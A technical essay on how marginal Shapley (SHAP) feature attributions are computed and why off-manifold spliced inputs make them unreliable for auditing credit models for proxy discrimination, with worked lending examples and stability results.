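# Marginal Shapley attributions in audits for proxy discrimination: the problem of unrealistic inputs

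## Auditing a deployed model for proxy discrimination with feature attributions

A feature attribution is a set of numbers that divides one output of a predictive model among the model's inputs. Suppose a credit model predicts a 30% chance of default for one applicant and a 20% chance for applicants on average. An attribution splits the ten-point difference among income, past repayments, age and the model's other inputs. The best-known method comes from the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, and most practitioners know it through a software package called SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). Lenders, insurers and researchers use it to explain single decisions, to find faults in models, and to check whether a deployed model bases decisions on a protected attribute, which is a trait such as sex or race that the law or an ethical rule forbids as a basis for decisions.

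A model can still discriminate by a protected attribute after the column that records it is deleted, because other columns may carry the same information. A proxy is a feature, or a combination of features, that carries information about the protected attribute and can stand in for it. Auditors can use Shapley scores to look for proxies, since the scores rank every column by its effect on the output and computing them takes only the ability to run the model on chosen inputs. But the usual version runs the model on combinations of values that no real person has, where training has not fixed the model's behaviour, so it is uncertain how much the scores prove about proxies.

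### What counts as proxy discrimination

Nearly everyone condemns proxy discrimination, but not everyone defines it the same way. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) collects definitions from earlier work and sorts them by whether they rest on statistical dependence, causal effect or intention.

On the dependence view, a feature is a proxy for race if it predicts race. This is easy to test, but most interesting variables qualify because they correlate with race at least weakly. Anupam Datta and colleagues therefore use a stricter definition, under which a feature is a perfect proxy only if it and the attribute determine each other. In a gym with separate locker rooms for men and women, the room is a perfect proxy for sex, but the locker number is not, because knowing a person's sex does not reveal which locker they have. Even a strong correlation with race does not show that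 a model uses a feature as a stand-in for race. A genetic test for the sickle-cell allele correlates with race, but there is plainly another reason to use it in a model that predicts sickle cell anaemia.

Causal definitions depend on whether the feature changes the output. Datta and colleagues call a feature influential if, for some setting of the other inputs, changing it alone changes the model's output, even if no real person has that setting. Niki Kilbertus and colleagues instead test for a total effect, which exists if intervening on the feature in the world, and letting everything that depends on it respond, shifts the distribution of outputs. Definitions by intention depend on why a choice was made, as when a lender selects one group of people in order to reach another.

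A lending case shows how dependence, influence, total effect and intention can differ. Suppose a credit model uses zip code and monthly housing cost in a city where zip code correlates with race. An address in an expensive district adds ten points to the score, and the higher housing cost there subtracts ten. Zip code is a proxy for race by dependence, because the two are correlated. It is also influential, since changing only the zip code on the form moves the score by ten points. But its total effect is zero, because a family that actually moved to the district would also pay the higher housing cost, leaving its score unchanged. The lender included zip code because it bears on the value of the collateral, so there is no intention to reach a racial group. The cancelling effects follow an abstract example of Tschantz's. Conversely, a lender who picks zip codes in the false belief that they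 track race in its town has the intention without the dependence.

Tschantz concludes that no single definition is correct. The term covers a cluster of concerns, and it fits better when more of these relations hold and when they are stronger. A feature attribution can therefore help an auditor assess only part of the cluster. It measures something like use, meaning how far a column moves the output. Measuring how well the column predicts race takes a separate calculation, and the attribution does not show why anyone included the column.

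### The Shapley formula

Shapley's original problem was how to share the earnings of a team. Let *N* be a set of *n* players, and let *v*(*S*) be what the players in a subset *S* can earn without the rest. The share of player *i* is

$$\varphi_i(v)=\sum_{S\,:\,i\notin S} w_S\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr],\qquad w_S=\frac{1}{n\binom{n-1}{|S|}}.$$

The sum runs over every subset *S* that excludes *i*, and the bracket is what *i* adds by joining *S*. The binomial coefficient in the weight *w* counts the subsets of the other *n* − 1 players that are the same size as *S*. The weight is the share of all orderings of the players in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. The Shapley value is therefore the average of what *i* adds over all orderings, and each subset size carries the same total weight, 1/*n*.

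Sheh (2026), in *Shapley Values and the Reason for Explanation*, gives an example of three people paddling a kayak for an hour. Alice covers 5 km alone. Bob covers 4 km alone and 7 with Alice, Carol covers 6 alone and 8 with Alice, and Bob and Carol cover 7 together and 9 with Alice. Alice therefore adds 5, 3, 2 and 2 km in the four cases. Weighting these by 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3 and adding them gives her a share of 3⅙ km. The same calculation gives Bob 2⅙ km and Carol 3⅔ km, and the three shares add up to the 9 km they cover together.

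To apply Shapley's formula to a model, an auditor treats the features as players. A coalition is then a set of features held at their values for the person being explained. The value function *v* assigns a model output to each coalition, as if only those features were known. With every feature in the coalition, *v* is the model's actual output for that person, and with none it is the average output over everyone. For coalitions in between, the missing values usually have to be filled in, because most models will not run without them. Shapley's formula does not specify how to do this. The marginal version draws the missing values from the data without regard to the known ones. Other versions fill them in differently, and the choice can change the scores a great deal.

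Whatever the choice, the scores satisfy four axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to *v*(*N*) − *v*(∅), the gap between this person's output and the average.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every coalition get the same score.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- Linearity: if one game is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.

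These properties account for much of the method's appeal. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, say that machine-learning practitioners like efficiency most. But the axioms constrain the scores only once *v* has been chosen, and they hold even if *v* is a bad choice. The dummy axiom is especially easy to misread in an audit. It guarantees a score of zero to a column that adds nothing to *v*, but a column that the model's code ignores can still add something to *v*, depending on the rule for filling in missing values.

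The formula yields local scores, one per feature for each person. Analysts usually draw a person's scores as a waterfall chart, in which each feature's bar moves the prediction up or down from the average until it reaches that person's own. Questions about discrimination concern a whole portfolio, so auditors aggregate the scores. A feature's global score is usually the mean of its absolute local scores, because positive and negative scores can cancel. If a feature adds 0.1 to the predicted risk of every woman and subtracts 0.1 from that of every man, in a population split evenly, the plain average is zero but the mean absolute score is 0.1. Auditors who care about direction keep the signs and compare the two groups' averages, or plot everyone's local scores side by side in a beeswarm plot.

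Aggregation also loses information, because a column that matters a great deal for 1% of applicants and not at all for the rest gets a small global score.

### What auditors conclude from the scores

With a global score for every column in hand, an auditor typically draws one or more of three inferences:

1. The protected column scores near zero, so the model does not use the protected attribute.
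2. A column that correlates with the attribute scores high, so the model uses that column as a proxy.
3. A column that correlates with the attribute scores near zero, so the column is cleared.

The inference about the protected column is possible only if that column is among the model's inputs, which happens more often than one might expect. American credit law, for example, treats age as a protected characteristic but lets a statistically sound scoring system take it into account. Developers may also deliberately leave a protected column in a test model to see how the model uses it.

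Auditors infer that a column is a proxy when it correlates with the protected attribute and has a high attribution score, assuming that the two facts are connected. In Tschantz's terms, this evidence shows that the column could stand in for the attribute and that the model uses the column, but not that the model uses it for that reason. Clearing a column probably has the largest practical effect of the three, because nobody goes back to investigate a column that ranked at the bottom.

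In a recent audit, *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026) trained models to predict default from a public file of 30,000 credit records from Taiwan, leaving out gender. They tested twelve configurations, combining two kinds of model (logistic regression and XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees), three ways of correcting for the scarcity of defaults, and inputs with or without age, education and marital status. All twelve were between 76% and 78% accurate, and they report that all passed three standard tests of fairness between groups. On one of these, the disparate-impact ratio, a score of 1 means parity, and the best configuration scored 0.99.

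The SHAP scores led Navya and colleagues to a harsher verdict. In the default models that included personal columns, age, education and marital status each outranked every financial column, and marital status reached a normalised score of 0.195. In those with only financial columns, the most recent repayment status ranked highest, with scores up to 0.29, and credit limit was also among the more important columns, at up to 0.11. Navya and colleagues then trained a second set of models to predict gender from the remaining columns. The best reached an AUC of 0.65, where AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Age (up to 0.214), credit limit (0.199) and the latest bill (0.220) also had high SHAP scores in the gender models. From the overlap, Navya and colleagues concluded that marital status, age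 and credit limit act as proxies for gender, and that the default models discriminate through them.

This is a fairly pure example of the second inference, and the evidence does not fully support the conclusion. Age could predict default equally well among men and among women and also differ between the sexes, in which case it would score high in both sets of models without standing in for gender in either. An AUC of 0.65 indicates a real but modest signal. Navya and colleagues also compared the SHAP scores of men and women and found the largest gap for age (a T-statistic of −6.976), which they took to mean that the models assess men and women by different signals. But the models that predicted default had no gender column, so a man and a woman with the same recorded values get the same prediction, and the gap must come from how those values are distributed among men and women. The paper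 also does not name the value function behind its SHAP scores, so a reader cannot tell what inputs the software fed to the models to compute them.

### Who wants this evidence

American lenders had a use for attributions before anyone used them to look for proxies. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to notify applicants they turn down, and Miroshnikov and colleagues, at the lender Discover Financial Services, cite that duty as a reason to work out which attributes contributed to the refusal. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), removed liability under the Act for disparate impact, meaning neutral policies that disproportionately burden a protected group without adequate justification. The change took effect on 21 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *CFPB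 Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Liability for disparate treatment remains, including for neutral criteria used as proxies, as another firm notes in Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

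The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the rule on 29 October (Rouzer 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Law360 counts this as the second suit against it (*CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*). Lenders also still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act and some state laws, as industry commenters told the CFPB. For credit outside housing, though, the federal question has shifted from effects towards intention, the part of Tschantz's cluster that attributions help with least. A high score for a suspicious column can prompt an examiner to ask why the lender included it, but it doesn't reveal the lender's reason.

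Colorado and New York require insurers to show that their pricing does not discriminate (Huang and Hooker, 2026, *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*), though the standard tests are regressions on the prices themselves. Insurance regulators are also looking at Shapley values. In February 2026, Sheh presented the kayak example to a book club run by a task force of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which American state regulators coordinate, and spent part of the talk on a flaw in the method.

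### Realistic inputs and the two-column example

The fault concerns inputs that do not exist. Sheh gives the example of a model that takes age and height, and is given a one-year-old who is six feet tall. Each value is common in the data, but the combination is impossible. The model will still return a number, but because the training data contains no such infants, that number is an extrapolation and, in Sheh's view, likely to be random.

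The data manifold is the region of feature combinations that occur in the data, and an input outside it is off-manifold. The region need not be a smooth surface, as the geometric term might suggest. When every column has only a few possible values, the manifold is the list of combinations with a frequency above zero. With continuous columns, almost every exact combination is new, so whether an input is on the manifold depends on whether the data include similar people, and the boundary is blurred. In credit files, a nineteen-year-old with twenty years of mortgage payments would be off-manifold.

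A lending model with two binary columns is small enough to work through by hand. The model *f* returns a score, *f*(*A*, *Z*), where *A* is the applicant's sex and *Z* is a job code, each recorded as 0 or 1. Half the applicants are in each sex group. In the exact version of the example, the two columns always agree. In the 2% version, they disagree for 2% of applicants, half with *A* = 0 and *Z* = 1 and half with *A* = 1 and *Z* = 0.

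| *A* (sex) | *Z* (job code) | Exact version | 2% version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 49% |
| 0 | 1 | 0% | 1% |
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 1% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 49% |

In the exact version, *Z* is a perfect proxy even by the strict definition of Datta and colleagues, since each column determines the other, and the two mismatched combinations are off-manifold. In the 2% version, all four combinations are on the manifold, but the mismatched ones are rare, with 100 applicants each out of 10,000. Guessing sex from the job code is right 98% of the time, and the AUC is 0.98, compared with at most 0.65 in the Taiwan data. Such an extreme proxy is a useful test because a method that misses it can hardly be relied on to detect weaker ones. In both versions, each column has half the applicants at 0 and half at 1, so the versions differ only in how the columns' values are paired.

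With two features the Shapley formula shrinks to two terms. The score of the sex column is

$$\varphi_A=\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{A\})-v(\varnothing)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{A,Z\})-v(\{Z\})\bigr],$$

and exchanging *A* and *Z* gives the score of the job code. Two of the four quantities are common ground: *v*({*A*, *Z*}) is the model's output for the applicant in question, and *v*(∅) is its average output over all applicants. That leaves *v*({*A*}) and *v*({*Z*}), the outputs to assign when the auditor holds only the sex or only the job code fixed, and it is over these two numbers that the versions of the Shapley value part ways.

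## How marginal Shapley values are computed, and the case for them

The marginal version of the Shapley value settles both numbers with one rule: it draws the missing features from the data without regard to the known ones. For an applicant with values *x* and a coalition *S*, the value function is

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,\,X_{\text{rest}})\bigr],$$

where *x*<sub>*S*</sub> stands for the applicant's values in the coalition and *X*<sub>rest</sub> for the missing features of a randomly chosen person. All the missing values come from the same person, so they fit one another. As Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, a comparison of eight Shapley variants, the rule breaks only the link between the missing features and the known ones. If the coalition contains only age, for example, a nineteen-year-old applicant may receive the income and the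 mortgage history of the same sixty-year-old. The income and the mortgage go together, but neither goes with the age.

### The calculation step by step

To compute the scores, an auditor needs the applicant's row, a sample of other people's rows (the background data) and a way to run the model. The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a coalition of columns.
2. Take each background row in turn and overwrite the coalition's columns with the applicant's values. The result is a spliced input, which joins some values of one person to the remaining values of another.
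3. Run the model on all the spliced inputs and average the outputs. The average is the estimate of *v*(*S*).
4. Repeat for every other coalition.
5. Put the values into the Shapley formula.

Suppose the lending model uses only sex, so that *f*(*A*, *Z*) = *A*, and the auditor wants to explain its output for an applicant with *A* = *Z* = 1. In the exact version of the example, half the background rows are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1), so each coalition requires two runs of the model.

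| Coalition | Inputs to the model (*A*, *Z*) | Outputs | *v*(*S*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) and (1, 1) | 0 and 1 | 1/2 |
| *A* | (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| *Z* | (0, 1) and (1, 1) | 0 and 1 | 1/2 |
| *A* and *Z* | (1, 1) and (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | 1 |

Putting these values into the two-feature formula gives

$$\varphi_A=\tfrac12\bigl(1-\tfrac12\bigr)+\tfrac12\bigl(1-\tfrac12\bigr)=\tfrac12,\qquad \varphi_Z=\tfrac12\bigl(\tfrac12-\tfrac12\bigr)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.$$

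Sex gets a score of 1/2, the whole gap between this applicant's output of 1 and the average of 1/2, and the job code gets 0. For an applicant with *A* = *Z* = 0 the scores are −1/2 and 0, so the global scores are 1/2 and 0. An auditor would correctly conclude that the model's output depends on sex and not on the job code.

The calculation used four combinations of inputs, two of which, (1, 0) and (0, 1), never occur in the data. This isn't a problem here, because the example specifies what *f* returns for every combination. The scores are the same in the 2% version, since each column still has half the applicants at 0 and half at 1. The mismatched combinations do occur in that version, but the method gives them far more weight than their frequency warrants. When the auditor holds *A* at 1, half the spliced inputs have *Z* = 0, compared with 2% of the real applicants with *A* = 1.

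The background rows also matter, because they determine whom the applicant is compared with. If every background row had *A* = 1, then *v*(∅) would be 1, and sex would score zero for this applicant even though the model's output depends only on sex. An auditor looking for discrimination by sex therefore needs both sexes in the background data.

### What the SHAP software computes

The number of coalitions doubles with each added column, so two columns have four coalitions and 20 columns have 1,048,576. With 20 columns, averaging over 100 background rows for each coalition would take about 105 million runs of the model to explain one applicant. Practical software uses shortcuts, and some of them change what the scores mean.

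KernelSHAP, which works with any model, comes from the paper that introduced SHAP. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that a weighted regression can produce Shapley values. Each coalition is a data point, *v*(*S*) is the outcome, and the predictors are zeros and ones that record which columns are in the coalition. The fitted coefficients are exactly the Shapley values if a coalition of size |*S*|, out of *n* columns, has the weight

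$$k(S)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}.$$

This weight is infinite for the empty and the full coalition, which forces the scores to add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the average output. The regression saves time because it can be run on a sample of coalitions to get approximate scores. According to SHAP's documentation, the default sample size is 2,048 plus twice the number of columns. For 20 columns, that is 2,088 coalitions, about 0.2% of the total.

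Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values by the conditional expectation, the average output among people who share the known values. Because that is hard to estimate, they assumed that the features are independent and replaced it with the unconditional average, which gives marginal values. If the features are independent, the two averages are equal, because some of a person's values carry no information about the others. In the lending example, the features are far from independent. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, consider the value function often the most consequential choice in a Shapley analysis, and their ten-item checklist for studies includes reporting such choices.

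Another KernelSHAP default, in place since version 0.47.0, keeps only the top ten features for each prediction. In a model with 30 columns, at least 20 then score exactly zero for each applicant. A weak proxy could easily be among them, so an auditor who wants to clear columns of being proxies has to change this setting first.

TreeSHAP is a faster algorithm for decision trees and for models that combine many trees, such as XGBoost. Its two modes treat missing features differently.

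The interventional mode computes the marginal average over the background rows the user supplies. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) proves that it avoids the exponential computation by working through the paths of each tree instead of the coalitions. For a given applicant and background row, a spliced input reaches the end of a path only if certain columns come from the applicant and certain others from the background person, so the algorithm can calculate each path's contribution directly.

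Running time still grows with the number of background rows. SHAP's TreeSHAP documentation recommends between 100 and 1,000, but SHAP's standard routine for tabular data keeps only 100 unless the user raises the limit. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues, 2024) lists the interventional mode as using at most 100 rows. SHAP did not log a message about discarded rows until version 0.52.0, released on 28 May 2026 (*Release notes*, 2026). With 100 random rows from the lending data, the share of people with *A* = 1 has a standard error of five percentage points, so the score of 1/2 for sex would typically come out between 0.45 and 0.55, while the job code would still score exactly zero.

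The path-dependent mode needs no background data. The algorithm follows the applicant's value when a tree splits on a known feature, but when the split is on a missing feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the number of training examples that took it. TreeSHAP uses this mode by default when the user supplies no background data, and the interventional mode otherwise. Liu and colleagues report that XGBoost and LightGBM, another popular tree library, also use the path-dependent mode.

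Path-dependent scores may not respect the correlations in the data, even though their branch weights come from real training examples. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, using survey data about drug use. They trained a random forest to predict from ten yes-or-no columns whether a person had taken LSD. There were few enough possible combinations that they could calculate the conditional scores directly from the data. The path-dependent scores did not match the conditional scores. Instead, they roughly followed the marginal scores, but were larger for the most predictive column and somewhat smaller for the others. Frye and colleagues attribute this difference to the order of the splits, because trees tend to split on predictive columns first and the algorithm gives higher scores to columns that are split on early.

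Path-dependent scores are also unreliable estimates of marginal values. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) presents two trees that compute the same function but whose path-dependent scores rank the features differently. Liu and colleagues proved that when features depend on one another, the error can persist no matter how much data the software has.

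The 2% version of the lending example shows how this happens. One tree computes *f* = *A* with a single split on sex. Another splits on the job code first and then on sex in both branches. The two trees return the same output for every input. For the applicant with *A* = *Z* = 1, the path-dependent scores of the single-split tree are 1/2 for sex and 0 for the job code. In the other tree, 98% of the training examples in the branch with *Z* = 1 also have *A* = 1, so *v*({*Z*}) rises from 1/2 to 0.98, and the scores become 0.26 for sex and 0.24 for the job code. An auditor would therefore suspect the job code if the lender used the second tree, but clear it if the lender used the first. Navya and colleagues do not name their value function, so a reader cannot assume that the scores of their XGBoost models are marginal.

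### The causal argument for the marginal average

Lundberg and Lee treated the marginal average as a convenient approximation of the conditional average. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argued in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that the marginal average was the right quantity, and that researchers who tried to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional average more accurately were moving further from it.

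Janzing and colleagues distinguish a person's real features from the values typed into the program. An applicant has a sex and a job, and the loan form has a field for each. Normally the fields match the facts, but an auditor can type a different value into the sex field without changing the applicant's job or the entry in the job-code field. They therefore treat the program as a causal system of its own, in which the inputs cause the output and no input causes another.

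In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, do(*X*<sub>*S*</sub> = *x*<sub>*S*</sub>) means that someone sets the inputs in *S* to the given values, as opposed to merely observing that they have those values. Writing *Y* for the program's output, the marginal value function follows at once:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,\,X_{\text{rest}})\bigr].$$

The inputs in *S* now have the same fixed values for everyone. The other inputs still copy the features of real people, so they keep their usual joint distribution. Observing the values in *S* instead of setting them can change that distribution. In the exact version of the lending example, everyone with a 1 in the sex field also has a 1 in the job-code field, so an average over those people would mix the effects of the two fields.

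The argument requires no assumptions about how the features influence one another in the world. The equation holds whether sex affects people's choice of job or some third factor affects who applies for loans from each occupation. The argument requires only that the inputs determine the output, which is true of any deterministic program. Causal Shapley values, by contrast, require a causal graph of the real world.

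SHAP's documentation cites Janzing and colleagues when it describes the interventional mode. The word "interventional" can mislead, because the intervention only changes an entry on the application form. A high marginal score for sex shows that changing this entry changes the model's output, but not how the decision would differ if the applicant had been of the other sex all their life, which might also have affected their job and income.

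*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) endorses the argument and goes further, calling the conditional approach fundamentally flawed for correlated features because it presents correlations as causal effects that do not exist. This criticism is right for an auditor who wants to know what each input does to the output, but it is too sweeping, because an auditor may also want to know how much information about sex reaches the decision by any route, and that includes correlations.

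### Why the method appeals to auditors

Under the marginal rule, a column that the model does not use always scores zero. If changing column *i* never changes the output of *f*, then a spliced input gives the same output whether the value of *i* comes from the applicant or from the background person. So *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) = *v*(*S*) for every coalition *S*, and every term in the Shapley formula for *i* is zero. The dummy axiom alone does not guarantee this, and the conditional version can give credit to a column that the model does not use.

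This suits an auditor who wants to know which features the program uses. If a lender truthfully says that its model does not use the sex column, that column gets a marginal score of zero. As Filom and colleagues point out, the scores also depend only on the model's output for each input, so a lender cannot change them by rewriting the same function in different code. An outside auditor can compute them without seeing the code or modelling how the features depend on one another. Conditional scores require that modelling, which makes them much harder to estimate.

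Marginal scores also fit Datta and colleagues' definition of an influential feature, since each score averages the effects of changing one input alone. Janzing and colleagues acknowledge that their main ideas were already present, at least implicitly, in Datta's earlier work on measuring influence.

For a linear model, the marginal score has a simple form. It is the column's coefficient multiplied by the distance between the applicant's value and the mean:

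$$\varphi_i=\beta_i\,(x_i-\mu_i).$$

If each late payment adds 0.03 to the predicted risk, and an applicant has four late payments where the average is one, late payments have a marginal Shapley value of 0.09, regardless of their correlations with other columns.

Experiments in favour of the marginal version rely heavily on this formula. Janzing and colleagues compared marginal and conditional scores for linear models, using simulated data and measurements from smartphone sensors. They defined the true attribution as the coefficient multiplied by the distance from the mean, which is itself the marginal Shapley value, and found that the marginal scores were much closer to it. Their experiments show that the software estimates this quantity accurately, but not that it is the right quantity to estimate.

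A lending experiment in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) has a similar limitation. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by marginal or conditional score, then set up to ten of them to their average values, one at a time, and recorded how far the predicted log odds of default fell. The log odds fell much further when they followed the marginal ranking. But in a logistic regression, setting a feature to its mean lowers the log odds by exactly that feature's marginal score, so the marginal ranking was certain to produce the larger drop. The experiment also changes each feature without changing the others, which a real applicant often cannot do. For example, someone who halves their debt will usually lower their monthly payments as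 well.

Chen and colleagues, who include Lundberg, recommend marginal scores when the aim is to explain a particular model, such as the one a bank uses to refuse loans. They call these scores "true to the model". When the aim is to learn about the world through a model, they prefer conditional scores, which they call "true to the data". Fairness researchers still use both phrases. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), for instance, uses them to compare the two kinds of score on an income-prediction task.

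The same distinction provides a defence of spliced inputs. Liu and colleagues note that using the marginal average to estimate a real relationship between features and outcomes requires extra assumptions wherever features are dependent, because the data contain no evidence about combinations that never occur. Describing the trained model requires no such assumptions, because the model returns an output for a woman with a typically male job code whether or not such a woman was in the training data, and the lender will act on that output if she applies.

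## Why the training data do not fix the marginal score

This defence takes the trained model as given. But a lender trains its model on data, and models that fit those data equally well can give different outputs for inputs unlike those of any applicant in the data. The marginal score includes the model's outputs for such inputs in its average, so it depends on which outputs training happened to produce.

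### Two outputs that training leaves open

In the exact version of the lending example, every applicant is either (0, 0) or (1, 1). Suppose the model has learnt to return 0 for (0, 0) and 1 for (1, 1). The data contain no evidence about the two mismatched pairs, so let *f*(1, 0) = *u* and *f*(0, 1) = *w*, where *u* and *w* can be any numbers.

For an applicant with *A* = *Z* = 1, the average output *v*(∅) is still 1/2 and the actual output is still 1. When the auditor holds *A* at 1, half the background rows supply *Z* = 0 and half supply *Z* = 1, so *v*({*A*}) = (*u* + 1)/2. Holding *Z* at 1 gives *v*({*Z*}) = (*w* + 1)/2 in the same way. The score of the sex column is then

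$$\varphi_A=\tfrac12\Bigl(\tfrac{u+1}{2}-\tfrac12\Bigr)+\tfrac12\Bigl(1-\tfrac{w+1}{2}\Bigr)=\frac{1+u-w}{4}.$$

The score of the job code is (1 + *w* − *u*)/4, and the two scores add up to 1/2 for every *u* and *w*. An applicant with *A* = *Z* = 0 gets the same scores with the opposite sign, so the global scores follow the same formulas whenever the formulas give non-negative values.

If the outputs lie between 0 and 1, as probabilities do, the score for sex can be anything from 0 to 1/2, although each applicant gets the same output from all these models. If the model returns an unbounded number, such as log odds, the score has no such limits. The model *f* = 3*A* − 2*Z* also returns 0 for (0, 0) and 1 for (1, 1), but its scores are 1.5 for sex and −1 for the job code.

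In the 2% version, *u* and *w* affect real people, and they enter the average output, which becomes 0.49 + 0.01*u* + 0.01*w*. The other three values in the formula stay the same, so

$$\varphi_A=0.255+0.245\,u-0.255\,w.$$

The table compares five simple models. Its last column gives the share of applicants in the 2% version whose output differs from what *f* = *A* would give them.

| Model | *u* | *w* | Score for sex, exact | Score for sex, 2% | Outputs that differ from *f* = *A* |
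|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *f* = *A* | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% |
| *f* = *Z* | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| average of *A* and *Z* | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2% |
| 1 only if both are 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.255 | 1% |
| 1 if either is 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.245 | 1% |

Switching from a model that copies sex to one that copies the job code changes the decision for 200 of 10,000 applicants and moves the score for sex from 0.5 to 0, its whole range.

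The 2% version contains only a little evidence about *u* and *w*. Suppose the lender trains the model on past defaults, and 20% of borrowers default in each of the four groups. In a file of 10,000 borrowers, the observed default rate has a standard error of 4 percentage points in a mismatched group of 100, compared with about 0.6 points in a matched group of 4,900. If the training algorithm minimises the average error, better predictions for a mismatched group also do little to reduce that error, because each such group makes up only 1% of the file.

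### More columns, more freedom

Frye and colleagues generalise the argument to any number of columns. Suppose *d* hidden factors generate *n* features with very little noise. A person's features can then vary in only *d* independent directions, so they satisfy *n* − *d* equations. Each equation can be written as an expression that equals zero for every real person, and adding it to one of the model's inputs does not change the model's output for anyone in the data.

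The exact version has two features and one hidden factor, which leaves one equation, *Z* − *A* = 0. Adding *Z* − *A* to the first input of *f* = *A* gives the model *A* + (*Z* − *A*) = *Z*. Adding half of *Z* − *A* gives (*A* + *Z*)/2, the average of the two columns.

Each of the *n* − *d* expressions can be added to any of the *n* inputs, in any amount, so Frye and colleagues count *n*(*n* − *d*) dimensions of models that behave identically on the data. With 20 columns and five hidden factors, that is 300 dimensions. The true number is larger when the columns are continuous, because an expression that equals zero on the data still equals zero there when multiplied by any function. Frye and colleagues used such a model to hide a neural network's dependence on sex in census data, so equivalent models also exist outside tiny examples.

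Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, prove a related result on a grid. They divide a square into *k* × *k* cells, let the model take one value in each cell, and place all the data on the diagonal, where the two features are equal. With *k* = 10, 90 of the 100 cells contain no data. If any two such models have the same average output and give the same output for the person being explained, changing only the empty cells of one can make its marginal scores for that person match the other's. The scores therefore give an auditor no information about how the model treats anyone else on the diagonal. If the data fill the whole square and the auditor knows the grid, the scores carry some information about the model.

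### Close models with distant scores

Real data rarely satisfy exact equations, so it matters in practice whether models that nearly agree on the data have nearly the same scores. Miroshnikov and colleagues answer this question with a set of stability theorems. They measure the distance between two models as the square root of the average squared difference between their outputs over the population. This data-weighted *L*² distance ignores inputs that never occur. The distance between *f* = *A* and *f* = *Z* is 0 in the exact version and √0.02, or about 0.14, in the 2% version.

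For conditional Shapley values, they prove that

$$\bigl\lVert\varphi^{\text{cond}}(f)-\varphi^{\text{cond}}(g)\bigr\rVert\le\lVert f-g\rVert.$$

The right side is the distance between the models. The left side is the distance between their scores, calculated the same way, with the squared differences summed over the columns before averaging over people. Conditional scores are therefore continuous in this distance, so as two models get closer to agreeing on the data, their scores get closer too. In the 2% version, the conditional scores of *f* = *A* and *f* = *Z* are at most 0.14 apart.

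Marginal scores have no such general guarantee. In the 2% version, the two models' marginal scores are √0.5, or about 0.71, apart, which is five times the distance between the models. If only 0.02% of applicants had mismatched columns, the scores would still be about 0.71 apart, but this would be 50 times the distance between the models.

Stability can fail in two ways. First, the marginal score may be ill-defined, meaning that a model's outputs on the data do not determine it. This happens in the exact version, as an example adapted from Miroshnikov and colleagues shows. Suppose a model returns 1 when (*A*, *Z*) = (1, 0) and 0 otherwise. Every real applicant gets 0, as they would from a model that always returns 0. Yet for the applicant with *A* = *Z* = 1, the marginal scores are 1/4 for sex and −1/4 for the job code.

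Alternatively, the score may be well-defined but unbounded, which means that the distance between two models' scores can exceed any fixed multiple of the distance between the models. Miroshnikov and colleagues give an example with two columns that are noisy copies of the same quantity. Suppose that quantity has a standard deviation of 1, the noise in each copy has a standard deviation of 0.01, and the model returns ten times the difference between the copies. The copies nearly cancel, so the model's output has a standard deviation of only 0.14. But the marginal score of each column is ten times the column's value, up to sign, so each score has a standard deviation of 10. An auditor would see two very influential columns in a model whose output barely varies. With less noise, the output would vary even less, but the scores would stay almost the same size.

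Roughly speaking, the unbounded case arises when some combinations are arbitrarily rarer in the data than they would be if the columns were independent. In the 2% version, each mismatched pair makes up 1% of applicants, compared with 25% if the columns were independent. This ratio of 25 is large but finite, so the marginal score is well-defined and bounded, though much more sensitive than the conditional score.

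Marginal scores become stable under a different measure of distance, which gives weight to spliced inputs as well as real ones. For *n* columns, Miroshnikov and colleagues define the mixed measure

$$\widetilde P=\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S} P_S\otimes P_{\text{rest}},$$

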